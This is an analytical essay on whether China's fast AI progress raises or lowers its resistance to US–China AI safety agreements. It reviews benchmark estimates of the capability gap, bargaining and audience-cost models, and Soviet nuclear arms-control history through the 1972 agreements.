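# Whether Chinese AI progress lowers or raises Beijing's resistance to safety concessions

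## What the question asks and how far apart the two countries are

The United States and China build the world's most capable AI systems, and a worldwide limit on AI could not last long unless both governments accepted it. Proposals for joint rules range from an emergency telephone line to a halt in development. Whether China's leaders would accept any of them depends partly on how strong they believe China is, and Chinese AI has become much stronger in a short time.

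In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model close to the frontier (the most capable models in existence at a given time). American policymakers had taken comfort in a lead of six to twelve months, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that this lead may have collapsed. If China has caught up, it might be more willing to accept a joint limit, because it could sign as an equal without anyone at home seeing this as surrender. It might instead expect to win, and resist a limit that would stop the race just before it did. Kimi K3's release is consistent with both readings, so choosing between them requires looking at what Washington asked for on particular occasions, how far behind China was at the time, and how Beijing answered.

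Appearing to yield to American pressure hurts Beijing politically, whatever the agreement contains. The Communist Party teaches that foreign powers forced unequal treaties on a weak China for a century, and it bases part of its claim to rule on having ended that. *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, written before the May 2026 summit in Beijing, reports that leading strategists of the People's Liberation Army describe arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and that they blame Soviet concessions during the Cold War for part of the Soviet decline. Chris McGuire, who wrote it, ran AI policy toward China on President Biden's National Security Council and favours a hard line. American requests for restraint also tend to arrive alongside export controls, which restrict the sale of advanced chips and chipmaking tools to China. In a September 2026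 essay, Dario Amodei, the head of the American company Anthropic, called for slower AI development and for keeping the chip restrictions. The state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook", according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). Lim (2026) argues in *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms* that Beijing wants an equal say when countries set AI standards.

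### Safety concessions, from cheap to dear

A safety concession is anything Beijing accepts for the sake of AI safety that costs it freedom of action. The costs differ enormously. In rough order, from the cheapest:

1. **Attending talks.** American and Chinese officials met to discuss AI in Geneva in 2024. Washington sent technical experts; Beijing, McGuire writes, sent diplomats who complained about export controls.
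2. **An incident channel**, through which each side warns the other of a dangerous AI accident. The precedent is the hotline that Washington and Moscow agreed to in 1963, months after the Cuban Missile Crisis. Using such a channel means admitting that something has gone wrong.
3. **A declaration of principle.** In 2024 the two governments stated that a human, and never an AI, would decide on the use of nuclear weapons.
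4. **Common tests.** Both sides agree on what to measure and how. Britain and the United States already do this between themselves: UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came from a joint evaluation by the two governments' AI testing bodies, the AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.
5. **Shared results**, which expose both what a country's models can do and where they are weak.
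6. **Limits on releasing models.** Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. A rule that made the company pass a safety review first, or forbade publication, would belong here.
7. **A cap or pause on development**, such as a ceiling on the computing power that goes into training a model, or the slowdown that Amodei proposed.

The order would differ between countries. Limits on release would hurt China more than the United States, because its leading companies win users abroad by publishing mostly open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Such limits are also among the few that would matter much for safety, since users who host an open-weight model themselves can bypass its safeguards, as CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) points out. Sharing results may be a smaller concession for Beijing than it seems, because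 CAISI was able to download the Chinese model and run it on its own servers for that assessment. Beijing would give something up only by sharing results on models that Chinese companies have not yet released.

Beijing can welcome minor concessions while refusing major ones. On 14 September 2026 a Foreign Ministry spokesman answered Amodei's call for a slowdown by condemning "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". A day later Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to Washington, told a security conference in Beijing that the two countries should build up their dialogue on AI, ABC News reported. Cui no longer speaks for the government, but the two statements do not contradict each other. McGuire doubts that attending talks is a concession at all. Beijing has long wanted a dialogue, in his view because it hopes to get technology out of one. If he is right, we learn almost nothing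 about Beijing's resistance from its agreement to talks, and more from its answers to requests further down the list.

### Measuring the capability gap

The capability gap is the distance between the best Chinese models and the best American ones. Most measurements start from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored tasks. A model may do well on one benchmark and badly on another, so testers combine the scores from many benchmarks into an index.

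CAISI merges the results using item response theory, a method from school examinations that estimates pupils' ability and questions' difficulty together. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance that the model solves the task is σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. CAISI then rescales ability so that a 400-point increase multiplies the odds of success by ten. In CAISI (2026), DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model from the Hangzhou company DeepSeek, scored 800, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 14, so on a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro would solve half of the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 percent of the time.

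A gap of 460 points is hard to picture, so testers usually express gaps as months of lag, the time since an American model first performed as well as the best Chinese model does now. DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was then eight months old, so CAISI put the lag at eight months. McGuire uses the same figure.

Companies release models at intervals and the scores rarely match, so converting a score gap into months depends on what an analyst counts from. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the blogger scaling01, describes three options: the next American model above the Chinese one, the next one below it, or smooth trend lines through both sets of scores. On the merged index published by the research organisation Epoch AI, the choice puts Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 anywhere from five to eight and a half months behind. Kimi K2.6 came out on 20 April 2026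 and scored 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that level five months earlier, and GPT-5, which Kimi K2.6 only just beat, was eight and a half months old. A rough version of the trend-line method gives between six and seven months. It takes the distance to GPT-5.5 Pro, which appeared three days after Kimi K2.6 and scored 159.4, and divides it by the frontier's average pace of 14 points a year, as Epoch AI calculated it.

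The gap in computing power is far larger. Developers train and run models on specialized chips called AI accelerators, and McGuire estimates that China will produce only about 2 percent as much AI computing power as American firms in 2026. Chinese models are only eight months behind partly because Chinese companies also use American chips, which they buy where the rules allow, rent through cloud services and, McGuire says, smuggle. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens, Chinese AI labs are tightening*, describes labs that also narrow the gap by getting more out of each chip, though American federal agencies accuse six Chinese companies of training on American models, and analysts think both explanations have some merit. The 2 percent figure is therefore a poor measure of how good Chinese models are now. It matters more for whether China can keep up as training gets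 more expensive, and for how many people its models can serve.

Several other organizations publish estimates. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, relays a comparison of hacking skills by the British institute. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind frontier US* covers a report by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, gives scores for Chinese models on an index run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026). China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reports percentage figures for the gap from Stanford University and from Bloomberg Intelligence, a financial research firm.

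| Date (2026) | Comparison | Gap | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Stanford AI Index, top model of each country | 2.7 percent | China Daily |
| From January | Epoch index, best open-weight against best closed models | 4 months (8 points) on average | Epoch AI |
| May | CAISI index, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months | CAISI |
| July | CAISI index, GLM-5.2 by the Beijing company Z.ai | about 6 months | CAISI |
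| July | British hacking tests, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 months | Clark |
| August | Artificial Analysis index, GLM-5.2 and an updated DeepSeek V4 Pro | both at 53 points | Willison |
| September | The same index, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 | 66 points | Artificial Analysis |
| September | Mozilla, Chinese open-weight models | 4 months | Tom's Hardware |
| October | Bloomberg Intelligence, top models | about 3 percent | China Daily |

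The 13-point gap on the Artificial Analysis index probably overstates the distance between the two countries' best models, because it leaves out Kimi K3. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* reports that Kimi K3 trailed only two American models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, in Artificial Analysis's measurements.

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. On the benchmarks DeepSeek picked for its own report, V4 Pro looks about two months behind. CAISI included tests that it keeps private, which developers cannot train for, and V4 Pro did much worse on those. On a public set of contest mathematics problems, V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 both scored 96 percent. On a private test of rewriting software in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent. DeepSeek itself acknowledged a lag of three to six months, as the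 Council on Foreign Relations noted.

Kimi K3 was just as uneven. It ranked first in website coding by human preference but scored only about 39 percent on the hardest tier of a research mathematics benchmark, where some American models score close to 90, The Decoder reported. In a simulated attack on a company network, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the most capable American models reached 28.5, UK AISI and CAISI found. Analysts could therefore see very different gaps depending on whether they care about consumer products or cyberweapons.

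The percentages are the least trustworthy measures of the gap. A percentage lead is meaningful only on a scale with a true zero, which ability scales like CAISI's lack. On that scale, GPT-5.5's lead over DeepSeek V4 Pro is 37 percent of GPT-5.5's score. Adding 1,000 points to every model's score would not change which problems each model solves, but it would reduce the lead to 20 percent. Without the underlying scale, a gap of "three percent" could represent a few weeks or most of a year. A Chinese lag of roughly four to eight months seems the best summary of the tests up to September 2026, with longer lags in some of the hardest work.

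### The actual gap, the perceived gap and its direction

Those tests estimate the actual gap, but Beijing acts on the gap it perceives, which is harder to observe. Chinese media have given the flattering numbers a lot of coverage. In April, Caixin Global (2026) presented the Stanford result as near parity. In the China Daily article, Zhang Yaqin, who founded an AI institute at Tsinghua University, says that China was two to three years behind before DeepSeek's breakthrough and has since been two to three months behind. The latter gap is well under half of CAISI's estimate. The article also quotes Chinese experts on weaknesses in demanding reasoning, high-end chips and original research, so it is not just boasting. But China Daily is a state newspaper that writes in English for foreigners, so its coverage is weak evidence of what Xi Jinping's advisers believe.

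The evidence conflicts on whether the gap is narrowing. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 15 percent early in 2026, 9 percent in May and 3 percent by October. The British hacking tests also showed it shrinking, from between six and ten months through most of 2025. But The Decoder reported that CAISI's chart from May showed the gap widening, and the Council on Foreign Relations thought it might be growing because American companies use AI to speed up the development of their next models. Epoch AI's scores show little change. The best Chinese model trailed the best American one by 7.7 points in December 2025 and by 7.8 in April 2026, with error margins wide enough to hide a real shift.

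Some of this conflict may be only apparent. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi gave a median guess that the model was six months behind, and remarked that the lag had shrunk in months but that "the months are denser now". When the frontier moves faster, each month of lag contains more progress, so a country's lag can shrink in months while its models fall further behind in capability.

The arguments about Beijing's resistance depend on different aspects of the gap. If confidence makes agreement easier, the perceived gap matters much more than whether CAISI would confirm it. If success leads people to expect victory, the direction matters most, because a public that has watched the lag shrink from years to months will expect it to disappear. McGuire thinks only a wide American lead will bring Beijing to bargain. That requires both a large actual gap and a Beijing that has given up hope of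 closing it, and he does not think eight months is enough. When Trump went to Beijing in May 2026, CAISI's estimate of eight months, DeepSeek's of three to six months and Stanford's figure of 2.7 percent had all been published, and outsiders can only guess which of them the Chinese side had in mind.

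## Three arguments about how progress affects resistance

The confidence argument is that progress lowers Beijing's resistance, because a strong country can accept limits without looking weak. The expectations argument is that progress raises resistance, because success leads the Chinese public and elites to expect China to overtake America. The leverage argument is that a country refuses limits when it thinks it can catch up, so Beijing will bargain only if America has a wide lead. People who hold these views rarely spell out every step.

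### Confidence

China Books Review's *Before parity* appeared in April 2026, soon after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding security flaws in software that the company restricted access to it. The essay compares China to the Soviet Union and concludes from nuclear history that "a credible conversation on governance and control will not be possible" until Beijing has comparable capabilities.

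It doesn't explain why, but the reasoning is easy to infer. If China signed a limit while far behind, it would be making its inferiority official, and its leaders would be hurt politically at home for seeming to yield to a foreign power. As Chinese models improve, signing the same limit looks more like a deal between equals and does the leaders less political harm. China also has more to offer in exchange. Near parity, when both governments treat China as a peer or about to become one, the harm is small enough for a shared interest in avoiding disaster to outweigh it.

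*Before parity* treats comparable capabilities as necessary for serious talks, but it doesn't claim that parity would produce them. It recommends that the United States settle some principles while still ahead rather than wait. For example, when a new model crosses a defined capability threshold, there would be a pause for others to repair their defences, and Beijing would promise to do the same if a Chinese model ever took the lead.

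*DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (2025), by Goldstein and Salib, a philosopher and a law professor, also argues that a close race favours a truce, but for a different reason. They imagine a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser gets shot. A runner with a 9.5-mile head start might sensibly run, but two runners starting level would do better to call the race off.

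To illustrate how strong this effect is with invented numbers, suppose winning is worth 10 to either runner, losing is worth −100, and cancelling is worth 0. For a runner whose chance of winning is *p*, the expected value of running is 10*p* − 100(1 − *p*), which is positive only if *p* exceeds about 91 percent. With an even chance of winning, it is −45.

One objection is that AI has no finish line, and that a bigger lead may bring ever bigger rewards. Goldstein and Salib accept that this is possible and say such races have "momentum", meaning that each step ahead is worth more than the last. This gives the leader good reason to try harder. But two countries near a tie gain the least from extra effort, because a small lead is worth little and the opponent can match the spending.

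In the footrace, a runner with a 5 percent chance of winning expects to lose 94.5, and should want the race cancelled even more than a runner with an even chance does. If Beijing is the trailing runner, catching up therefore doesn't give it a stronger reason to stop. The leader is the one who starts to want the race cancelled, so Goldstein and Salib give a good reason to think Chinese progress would make Washington more willing to stop. This matters for Beijing too, since it can't accept a joint limit that Washington won't offer, but it doesn't follow that a stronger China resists less.

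The confidence argument reaches that conclusion only by relying on status and assuming that China, once it had caught up, would settle for a tie. China might instead see a tie as a step toward first place. Signing would then be less humiliating than before, but China would give up more by stopping. The historical support is also thin, because *Before parity* relies only on the Soviet case.

### Expectations

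The expectations argument draws on political science research that is not about AI. James Fearon's *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994) models a crisis as a contest of endurance in which each leader repeatedly chooses whether to attack, escalate or back down. A leader who backs down faces audience costs, a penalty at home that grows as the public confrontation goes on. Once a crisis has begun in this model, observable differences in military power do not directly affect which side backs down, but the side with the stronger domestic audience is less likely to do so.

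In the AI version of this argument, Chinese companies catch up, state media celebrate, and the public and the elite come to expect that China will win. Signing a limit would stop the race before that victory and disappoint them, so leaders who foresee this refuse. If Fearon's result carries over, then once the dispute was public, the expectations Xi Jinping had raised at home would matter more than a few months' difference on a capability index.

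Fearon thought democracies had stronger domestic audiences. Later research found that many autocracies have effective ones too, because senior officials can remove a leader, as Khrushchev's colleagues did in 1964. The main exceptions are regimes whose leader personally controls the security services and appointments. Xi has concentrated a good deal of power in his own hands, which may make him less vulnerable to removal than the argument requires.

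Some evidence comes from China. Weiss (2013), in *Authoritarian Signaling, Mass Audiences, and Nationalist Protest in China*, argues that nationalist protests let Chinese leaders show foreigners how vulnerable they are at home, and that the decision to allow or stifle a protest is informative because protests are risky and hard to repress. Official rhetoric can also make a compromise harder to announce. Brookings' *Why should America negotiate with China* describes a Chinese propaganda video, "Never Kneel Down", whose narrator promises that China won't back down.

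But audience costs arise when a leader breaks a threat or a commitment, which is what *Public opinion, international reputation, and audience costs in an authoritarian regime* (2020) tested on 5,375 Chinese adults. A public that merely hopes for victory has not been promised it. In the survey experiments behind *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises*, Chinese citizens disapproved more of inaction after an explicit threat to use force, but approved of vague threats that were not carried out. Beijing may therefore be able to talk tough about AI and still reach an agreement. It could even present a joint limit as proof that America now treats China as an equal, in which case China's success in AI would make concessions easier to defend at home, as the confidence argument predicts.

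Looking for cases of backlash won't settle whether fear of nationalist anger makes Beijing resist concessions. Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco (2018) argue in *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace* that if audience costs were large enough to observe, leaders would anticipate them and never back down. A Chinese leadership that feared nationalist anger would avoid any negotiation likely to end in a visible concession, so there would be no backlash to observe.

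### Leverage

McGuire makes the fullest case for the leverage argument:

1. Beijing's AI policy responds mainly to the risk of falling further behind, and much less to the risk that terrorists or other non-state actors misuse a model.
2. China thinks it can close an eight-month gap, so it won't accept a limit that would stop it from doing so.
3. Nobody could verify such a limit anyway, and a China close to parity would have little fear of punishment for breaking it.
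4. Much tighter export controls could stretch the American lead to 18 or 24 months.
5. Beijing would then regard American models as a profound threat. It would accept limits on itself in return for even modest limits on them, and would comply because superior American models could detect and punish cheating.

He calls this policy "maximum pressure" and would combine it with a dialogue that covers safety but not export controls. He rejects two alternatives as gambles. Washington could loosen the controls, let China catch up and hope that it behaves, or it could wait for an AI equivalent of the Cuban Missile Crisis to frighten Beijing into cooperating.

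Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who now runs the AI Policy Network, takes a similar view of leverage in Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has also credited the American lead with making talks possible. Beall says the 2024 talks in Geneva produced nothing "because there was no leverage". When he met Chinese advisers and laboratory directors in 2026, they complained about export controls, limits on renting computing power and blacklists of companies, then asked to talk about managing risk instead of competition. He takes this as a sign that pressure works. The complaints are weak evidence for that, since Chinese diplomats made the same complaint about export controls in Geneva. The request to discuss risk is more interesting, though asking for a conversation commits them to very little.

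Beijing might not bargain even if it were far behind. When Beall mentioned the nuclear agreements to a Chinese counterpart, the counterpart replied that they "did not end well for the Soviet Union". The military strategists McGuire cites draw the same lesson. People who think this way seem unlikely to make concessions when they are weakest. *Before parity* warns that the further behind China thinks it is, the more reason it has for sabotage. It is also unclear why the United States would limit its own models at all if it were two years ahead. McGuire concedes that China would have little leverage in such a negotiation.

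Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, share McGuire's distrust of Beijing and his support for export controls, but they think China already wants AI arms control because it is behind. They believe it hopes to slow everyone else down while it speeds up, and that it intends to cheat. They want Washington to reject all such agreements.

McGuire and these two critics of arms control are partly thinking of different limits. A freeze on all new training would hold China in second place, so a trailing China should resist it. It might welcome a ceiling that only American models had reached, because that would stop the Americans while China caught up. Analysts who claim that Beijing "resists limits" therefore need to specify which kind they mean.

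### A changing balance and the problem of inspection

All three arguments concern whether Beijing would want a deal, but two governments can both want a deal and still fail to make one. One reason is what Fearon calls a commitment problem in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). A rising state cannot credibly promise to limit its demands on a rival later, because once it is stronger it will be able to demand more, and nobody can enforce the promise.

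In his model, two states divide something worth 1 in each period. The rising state would win a war with probability *p*₁ now and *p*₂ from the next period on. War costs the declining state *c*, and each period counts for δ times as much as the one before. The declining state prefers to attack now if

δ*p*₂ − *p*₁ > *c*(1 − δ)².

Even a small shift can lead to war. If δ = 0.9, *c* = 1 and the rising state's chance of victory goes from 30 to 35 percent, the left side is 0.015 and the right side is 0.01, so the declining state attacks. Both sides know the balance of power, understand each other's motives and would prefer to avoid the cost of war, but the declining state fears the peace it would have to accept later.

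*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies this logic to the run-up to superintelligence and identifies a significant risk of pre-emptive war. The problem also affects much milder choices, such as whether to sell chips. *Before parity* calls for Beijing to promise restraint in case its models overtake America's. Beijing would make that promise while behind and have to keep it once ahead, when Washington could no longer enforce it. McGuire's plan has the reverse problem. If America stretched its lead to two years, it could not easily assure Beijing that it wouldn't use the lead to demand more.

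On Fearon's account, an expected change in the gap hinders bargaining more than the gap's size does. Both sides could bargain around a wide gap or a tie if they expected it to last, but bargaining is harder while one side is catching up. But Fearon also says a rising state may gain by limiting its own strength, because this removes its rival's reason to attack. By the same reasoning, a China that was catching up might accept some limits to head off tighter export controls.

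Inspection creates a different obstacle, because inspectors checking for cheating also learn other useful things. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) use this to explain why states so seldom limit their weapons. They point out that fear of secret cheating can't explain it alone, since states could let inspectors in. A workable deal has to reveal enough to expose cheating without giving the other side a military advantage.

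Their model shows how progress affects the first requirement. A state refrains from secret arming if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ δλ(*W* − *V*) − *k*.

The left side is what a state stands to lose by cheating. *S* is the total saving from the deal, which the other side can use as a reward, λ is the chance that secret arming succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that monitors catch an attempt that has not yet succeeded. The right side is the temptation to cheat, where *W* − *V* is the gain from success compared with punishment and *k* is the cost of trying. If *S* is 10, *W* − *V* is 50, *k* is 1 and there is no discounting, monitors must catch at least a third of the attempts that have not yet succeeded when secret arming has a 10 percent chance of success, and almost 88 percent when it has a 20 percent chance.

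Coe and Vaynman argue that states proficient in nuclear technology need closer watching, and the same should hold for AI. None of the three arguments accounts for this. Chinese progress could make Beijing more willing to sign an agreement but also lead Washington to demand inspections that Beijing would refuse.

Whether Beijing could tolerate those inspections depends on what it has to hide. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which spies could count in the dockyards, but not aircraft, because a factory that made civilian planes could quickly switch to bombers. Inspectors could have told the difference, but Britain refused to admit them. Its stocks had run so low that the navy minister worried about exposing the "bareness of the cupboard". AI resembles the aircraft more than the battleships. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) describes how states want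 to curb a costly military competition without giving up valuable civilian uses. What China has to hide might include smuggled chips, so progress in making its own could leave it with less to conceal.

Coe and Vaynman also show that outsiders can easily misread a refusal. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors because it feared that Washington would use what they learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons. If Beijing turns down inspections, it may object to the inspectors rather than the limit. A better method of checking can sometimes overcome that objection. In the talks on intermediate-range missiles in the 1980s, the United States dropped its demand for inspections anywhere at any time and proposed a sensor at a single factory, which could identify a banned missile without revealing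 the design of a permitted one. Moscow, which had also come to see inspections as less dangerous, agreed to a treaty in 1987.

### A worked example

The three arguments are easier to compare in a single condition. Let *R* be the value to Beijing of the risk that a limit removes, *K* the relative position it gives up, and *A* the domestic political cost. Beijing accepts if

*R* ≥ *K* + *A*.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that *R* is always 8. *K* is 2 when China is far behind, because China has little position to lose. *K* rises to 6 during catch-up, when a limit would stop China just short of its goal, and drops to 1 once China has caught up. The confidence argument implies that *A* falls with progress, while the expectations argument implies that it rises.

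| China's position | *K* | *A* falling | Total cost | Answer | *A* rising | Total cost | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far behind | 2 | 7 | 9 | refuse | 2 | 4 | accept |
| Catching up | 6 | 4 | 10 | refuse | 4 | 10 | refuse |
| Level | 1 | 3 | 4 | accept | 9 | 10 | refuse |

Both versions predict that China will refuse during catch-up, so a refusal in those years would not help in choosing between them. They differ when China is far behind and when it is level with the United States. The leverage argument is mostly about *K*. If *A* stays at 4 throughout, China accepts when far behind, refuses during catch-up, and accepts when level. McGuire predicts the first two responses. He makes no firm prediction about the third, and says only that Washington would have to hope China complied.

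These results depend heavily on the hump in *K*. For a ceiling that binds only the Americans, *K* could be negative for a trailing China. If *K* is −2, the far-behind China with the high domestic cost would accept, which is close to what Dodge and Hochberg expect. The low *K* at parity is based on the assumption that China doesn't expect to pull ahead. If it does, and *K* is 6 instead of 1, the confident China refuses too.

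The result is even more sensitive to *R*. If *R* rises from 8 to 10, Beijing accepts in all six cases, whatever happens to its pride or its public. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, explains the better prospects for talks in roughly this way. Singer thinks only the Americans came to Geneva to discuss extreme risks. Since then, the Shanghai AI Lab has developed its own tests for extreme risks, and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark called the results similar to his company's. McGuire's history of the Cold War also fits, since he says American and Soviet negotiators achieved nothing of substance until the Cuban Missile Crisis scared them.

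*R* may also depend on progress. If China has no dangerous models of its own, Beijing has only foreign ones to fear. Once Chinese companies can build a model like Mythos, Beijing also has to worry about what its own citizens and criminals might do with it. Progress could then lower resistance even if the confidence argument were wrong about status. This seems at least as plausible as the other mechanisms, but it would be hard to distinguish from them because Chinese capability and alarm would rise together.

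### What each argument predicts

The most useful cases are those in which the gap changed suddenly or nearly closed. How much Beijing had to give up also matters. *K* is close to zero for a small concession, such as attending talks, so Beijing's decision depends on the domestic drawbacks. A decision to cap development depends on both.

| Case | What changed | Confidence | Expectations | Leverage |
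|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet nuclear parity | Moscow drew level | Limits become possible | Limits become harder | Limits require American pressure |
| China's nuclear arsenal | A small arsenal grew | Refusal until much nearer parity | Refusal hardens with growth | Refusal while China can still catch up |
| DeepSeek | The gap seemed to shrink | Cheap concessions get easier | Even cheap ones get harder | Costly ones get harder |
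| Chinese-made chips | Dependence on America fell | Safety commitments get easier | Pride makes a trade for American chips harder | Washington has less to trade |
| Mythos | The American lead seemed to grow | Beijing resists more | Beijing resists less | Beijing resists less |
| Slowdown proposal | A costly request came near parity | Acceptance on equal terms | Refusal | Refusal while China hopes to catch up |

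Mythos is the clearest test of the confidence argument because it widened the gap that DeepSeek had narrowed. If Beijing became more willing to talk just after falling further behind, confidence can't be the reason, though fear of the model itself could be. According to New Books Network's summary, Jane Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) finds that causes unrelated to capability, such as leadership changes and social unrest, can also open the way to arms control.

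The expectations and leverage arguments are harder to tell apart, because both predict more resistance as China catches up. One way to do so is to compare how Beijing responds to public and private measures. A government that fears its own public should be more willing to accept burdensome measures if it can keep them quiet, and should avoid prominent gestures even when they have no other drawback. If it instead fears losing the race, it can sign public declarations freely, but it will refuse measures that slow its laboratories, whether public or private.

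## Soviet nuclear parity and the arms agreements of the 1970s

The Soviet Union is the main historical evidence that a rising power becomes easier to bargain with once it has caught up. In the early 1960s it was far behind the United States in strategic nuclear weapons, those that could reach the other country's homeland. It drew level in missiles around 1970, and in 1972 it signed the first agreements limiting both countries' strategic forces. *Before parity* relies on this sequence, which is correct. But Moscow also made concessions while it was far behind, and whether it ever drew level in the 1970s depends on what one counts.

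The table below shows forces at the end of each year. "Missiles" means launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles and submarine missiles, and "warheads" includes bombs on long-range aircraft. The Soviet warhead totals come from *US-USSR/Russian Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces* (Norris and Cochran, 1997), and the other columns come from earlier estimates that use the same definitions.

| End of year | US missiles | Soviet missiles | US warheads | Soviet warheads | What Moscow did |
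|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 347 | 102 | 3,451 | 497 | Signed the hotline and test ban agreements in 1963 |
| 1967 | 1,710 | 788 | 5,330 | 1,466 | Put off talks on missile defence |
| 1969 | 1,710 | 1,274 | 4,986 | 2,036 | Opened arms limitation talks |
| 1972 | 1,710 | 2,050 | 7,873 | 2,550 | Signed the ABM Treaty and the Interim Agreement |
| 1974 | 1,710 | 2,266 | 9,587 | 2,843 | Accepted equal ceilings at Vladivostok |
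| 1979 | 1,710 | 2,391 | 10,800 | 6,700 | Signed SALT II |

These counts are inexact. *U.S.-USSR Strategic Forces, 1962*, which draws on the historian Raymond Garthoff and on Robert McNamara, then the American defense secretary, gives more than 6,000 American warheads and about 300 Soviet ones. The American lead during the Cuban Missile Crisis was therefore between seven to one and twenty to one.

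### Concessions from behind

The missiles that Nikita Khrushchev sent to Cuba in 1962 would have doubled the Soviet missile force by the same count, but the United States could still have destroyed the Soviet Union in retaliation. Khrushchev withdrew the missiles, and in June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a hotline. In August they signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which prohibited nuclear tests everywhere except underground.

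If signing limits is too risky for a weak country, Moscow should have refused the 1963 test ban, especially as the treaty did nothing to hide Soviet weakness. McNamara told the Senate that the ban might increase American superiority, because the United States was better at testing underground. In private he made the leverage argument, telling Konrad Adenauer, the West German chancellor, that the West's growing military power had made the treaty possible.

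Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, explains the treaty differently, using declassified records and other historians' archival work. Khrushchev's failure in Cuba had convinced him that confrontation could achieve nothing more. He also feared a West German bomb, so he badly wanted a test ban, which would make it much harder for any country without nuclear weapons to develop them.

The collapse of the 1960 summit, after the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane, suggests that inferiority mattered less to Khrushchev than its public exposure. ChinaTalk's *Cold War Lessons for AI Dialogue* summarises the political scientist Joslyn Barnhart's argument that Khrushchev was close to pursuing a relaxation of tensions, and would have continued even after the U-2 flight if President Eisenhower had not publicly flaunted American spying capabilities. If she is right, the domestic political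 damage from a deal depends partly on how the stronger side behaves, and can shrink without the weaker side catching up.

### Kosygin's refusal at Glassboro

By June 1967 the Soviet build-up was well under way, but Moscow still had fewer than half as many missiles as Washington. President Johnson and McNamara met the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, in Glassboro, New Jersey, and asked him to discuss limits on anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs), the interceptors that shoot down incoming missiles. McNamara reasoned that each side would answer the other's defences by building more missiles to get through them, so both would spend a great deal without becoming safer. A government that trusted its defences might also be tempted to strike first.

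Kosygin found this perverse. According to the American summary, Read's *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State*, he replied that offensive weapons were the real source of tension and that he would consider limits only if they covered offence and defence together. He had been shocked by a speech in which McNamara called offensive weapons cheaper than defensive ones. The historian Hal Brands, in a passage quoted by ChinaTalk, reports him saying that "defense is moral, aggression is immoral!" Johnson kept asking when and where McNamara could meet Soviet representatives, but these records do not show Kosygin offering a date. According to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Kosygin saw no real prospects for disarmament while the Vietnam War continued and the Middle East remained unsettled.

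A trailing power had a good military reason to want missile defences. The U.S. State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–4–63, March 22* records American intelligence's prediction in March 1963 that Moscow might combine them with a smaller but very effective missile force to offset the American advantage. A limit on ABMs would have prevented this, so the Soviet Union had more to lose from a limit in 1967 than it would once it had enough missiles of its own.

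Vietnam is a poor explanation for the delay. In May 1972 American forces had just mined North Vietnam's harbours, but Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, still received President Nixon in Moscow and signed the arms agreements. The number of Soviet missiles had meanwhile risen from 788 to about 2,000. This is probably the best evidence that parity mattered, though the missiles weren't the only change. Sokov (2019) writes in *US-Soviet Arms Control During Détente* that it took time to persuade the Soviets of McNamara's view of missile defence, and that they never abandoned it once persuaded.

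### The agreements of 1972

Moscow agreed to negotiate in mid-1968, when parity was in sight but not yet reached. It had roughly three missiles for every five American ones and was adding hundreds a year. The Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia that August delayed the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which finally opened in Helsinki on 17 November 1969. Cameron cites the historian Vladislav Zubok, who thinks the Soviet leaders wanted to turn their growing power into "the coin of international diplomacy and prestige".

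The talks did not slow the Soviet build-up, which added nearly 800 missiles between the end of 1969 and the end of 1972. Meanwhile, Moscow and Washington had almost exchanged positions. At Glassboro, Kosygin had refused to discuss defensive weapons without offensive ones. By 1970 his government was pressing for a treaty on ABMs and resisting the limits on offensive missiles that Washington wanted.

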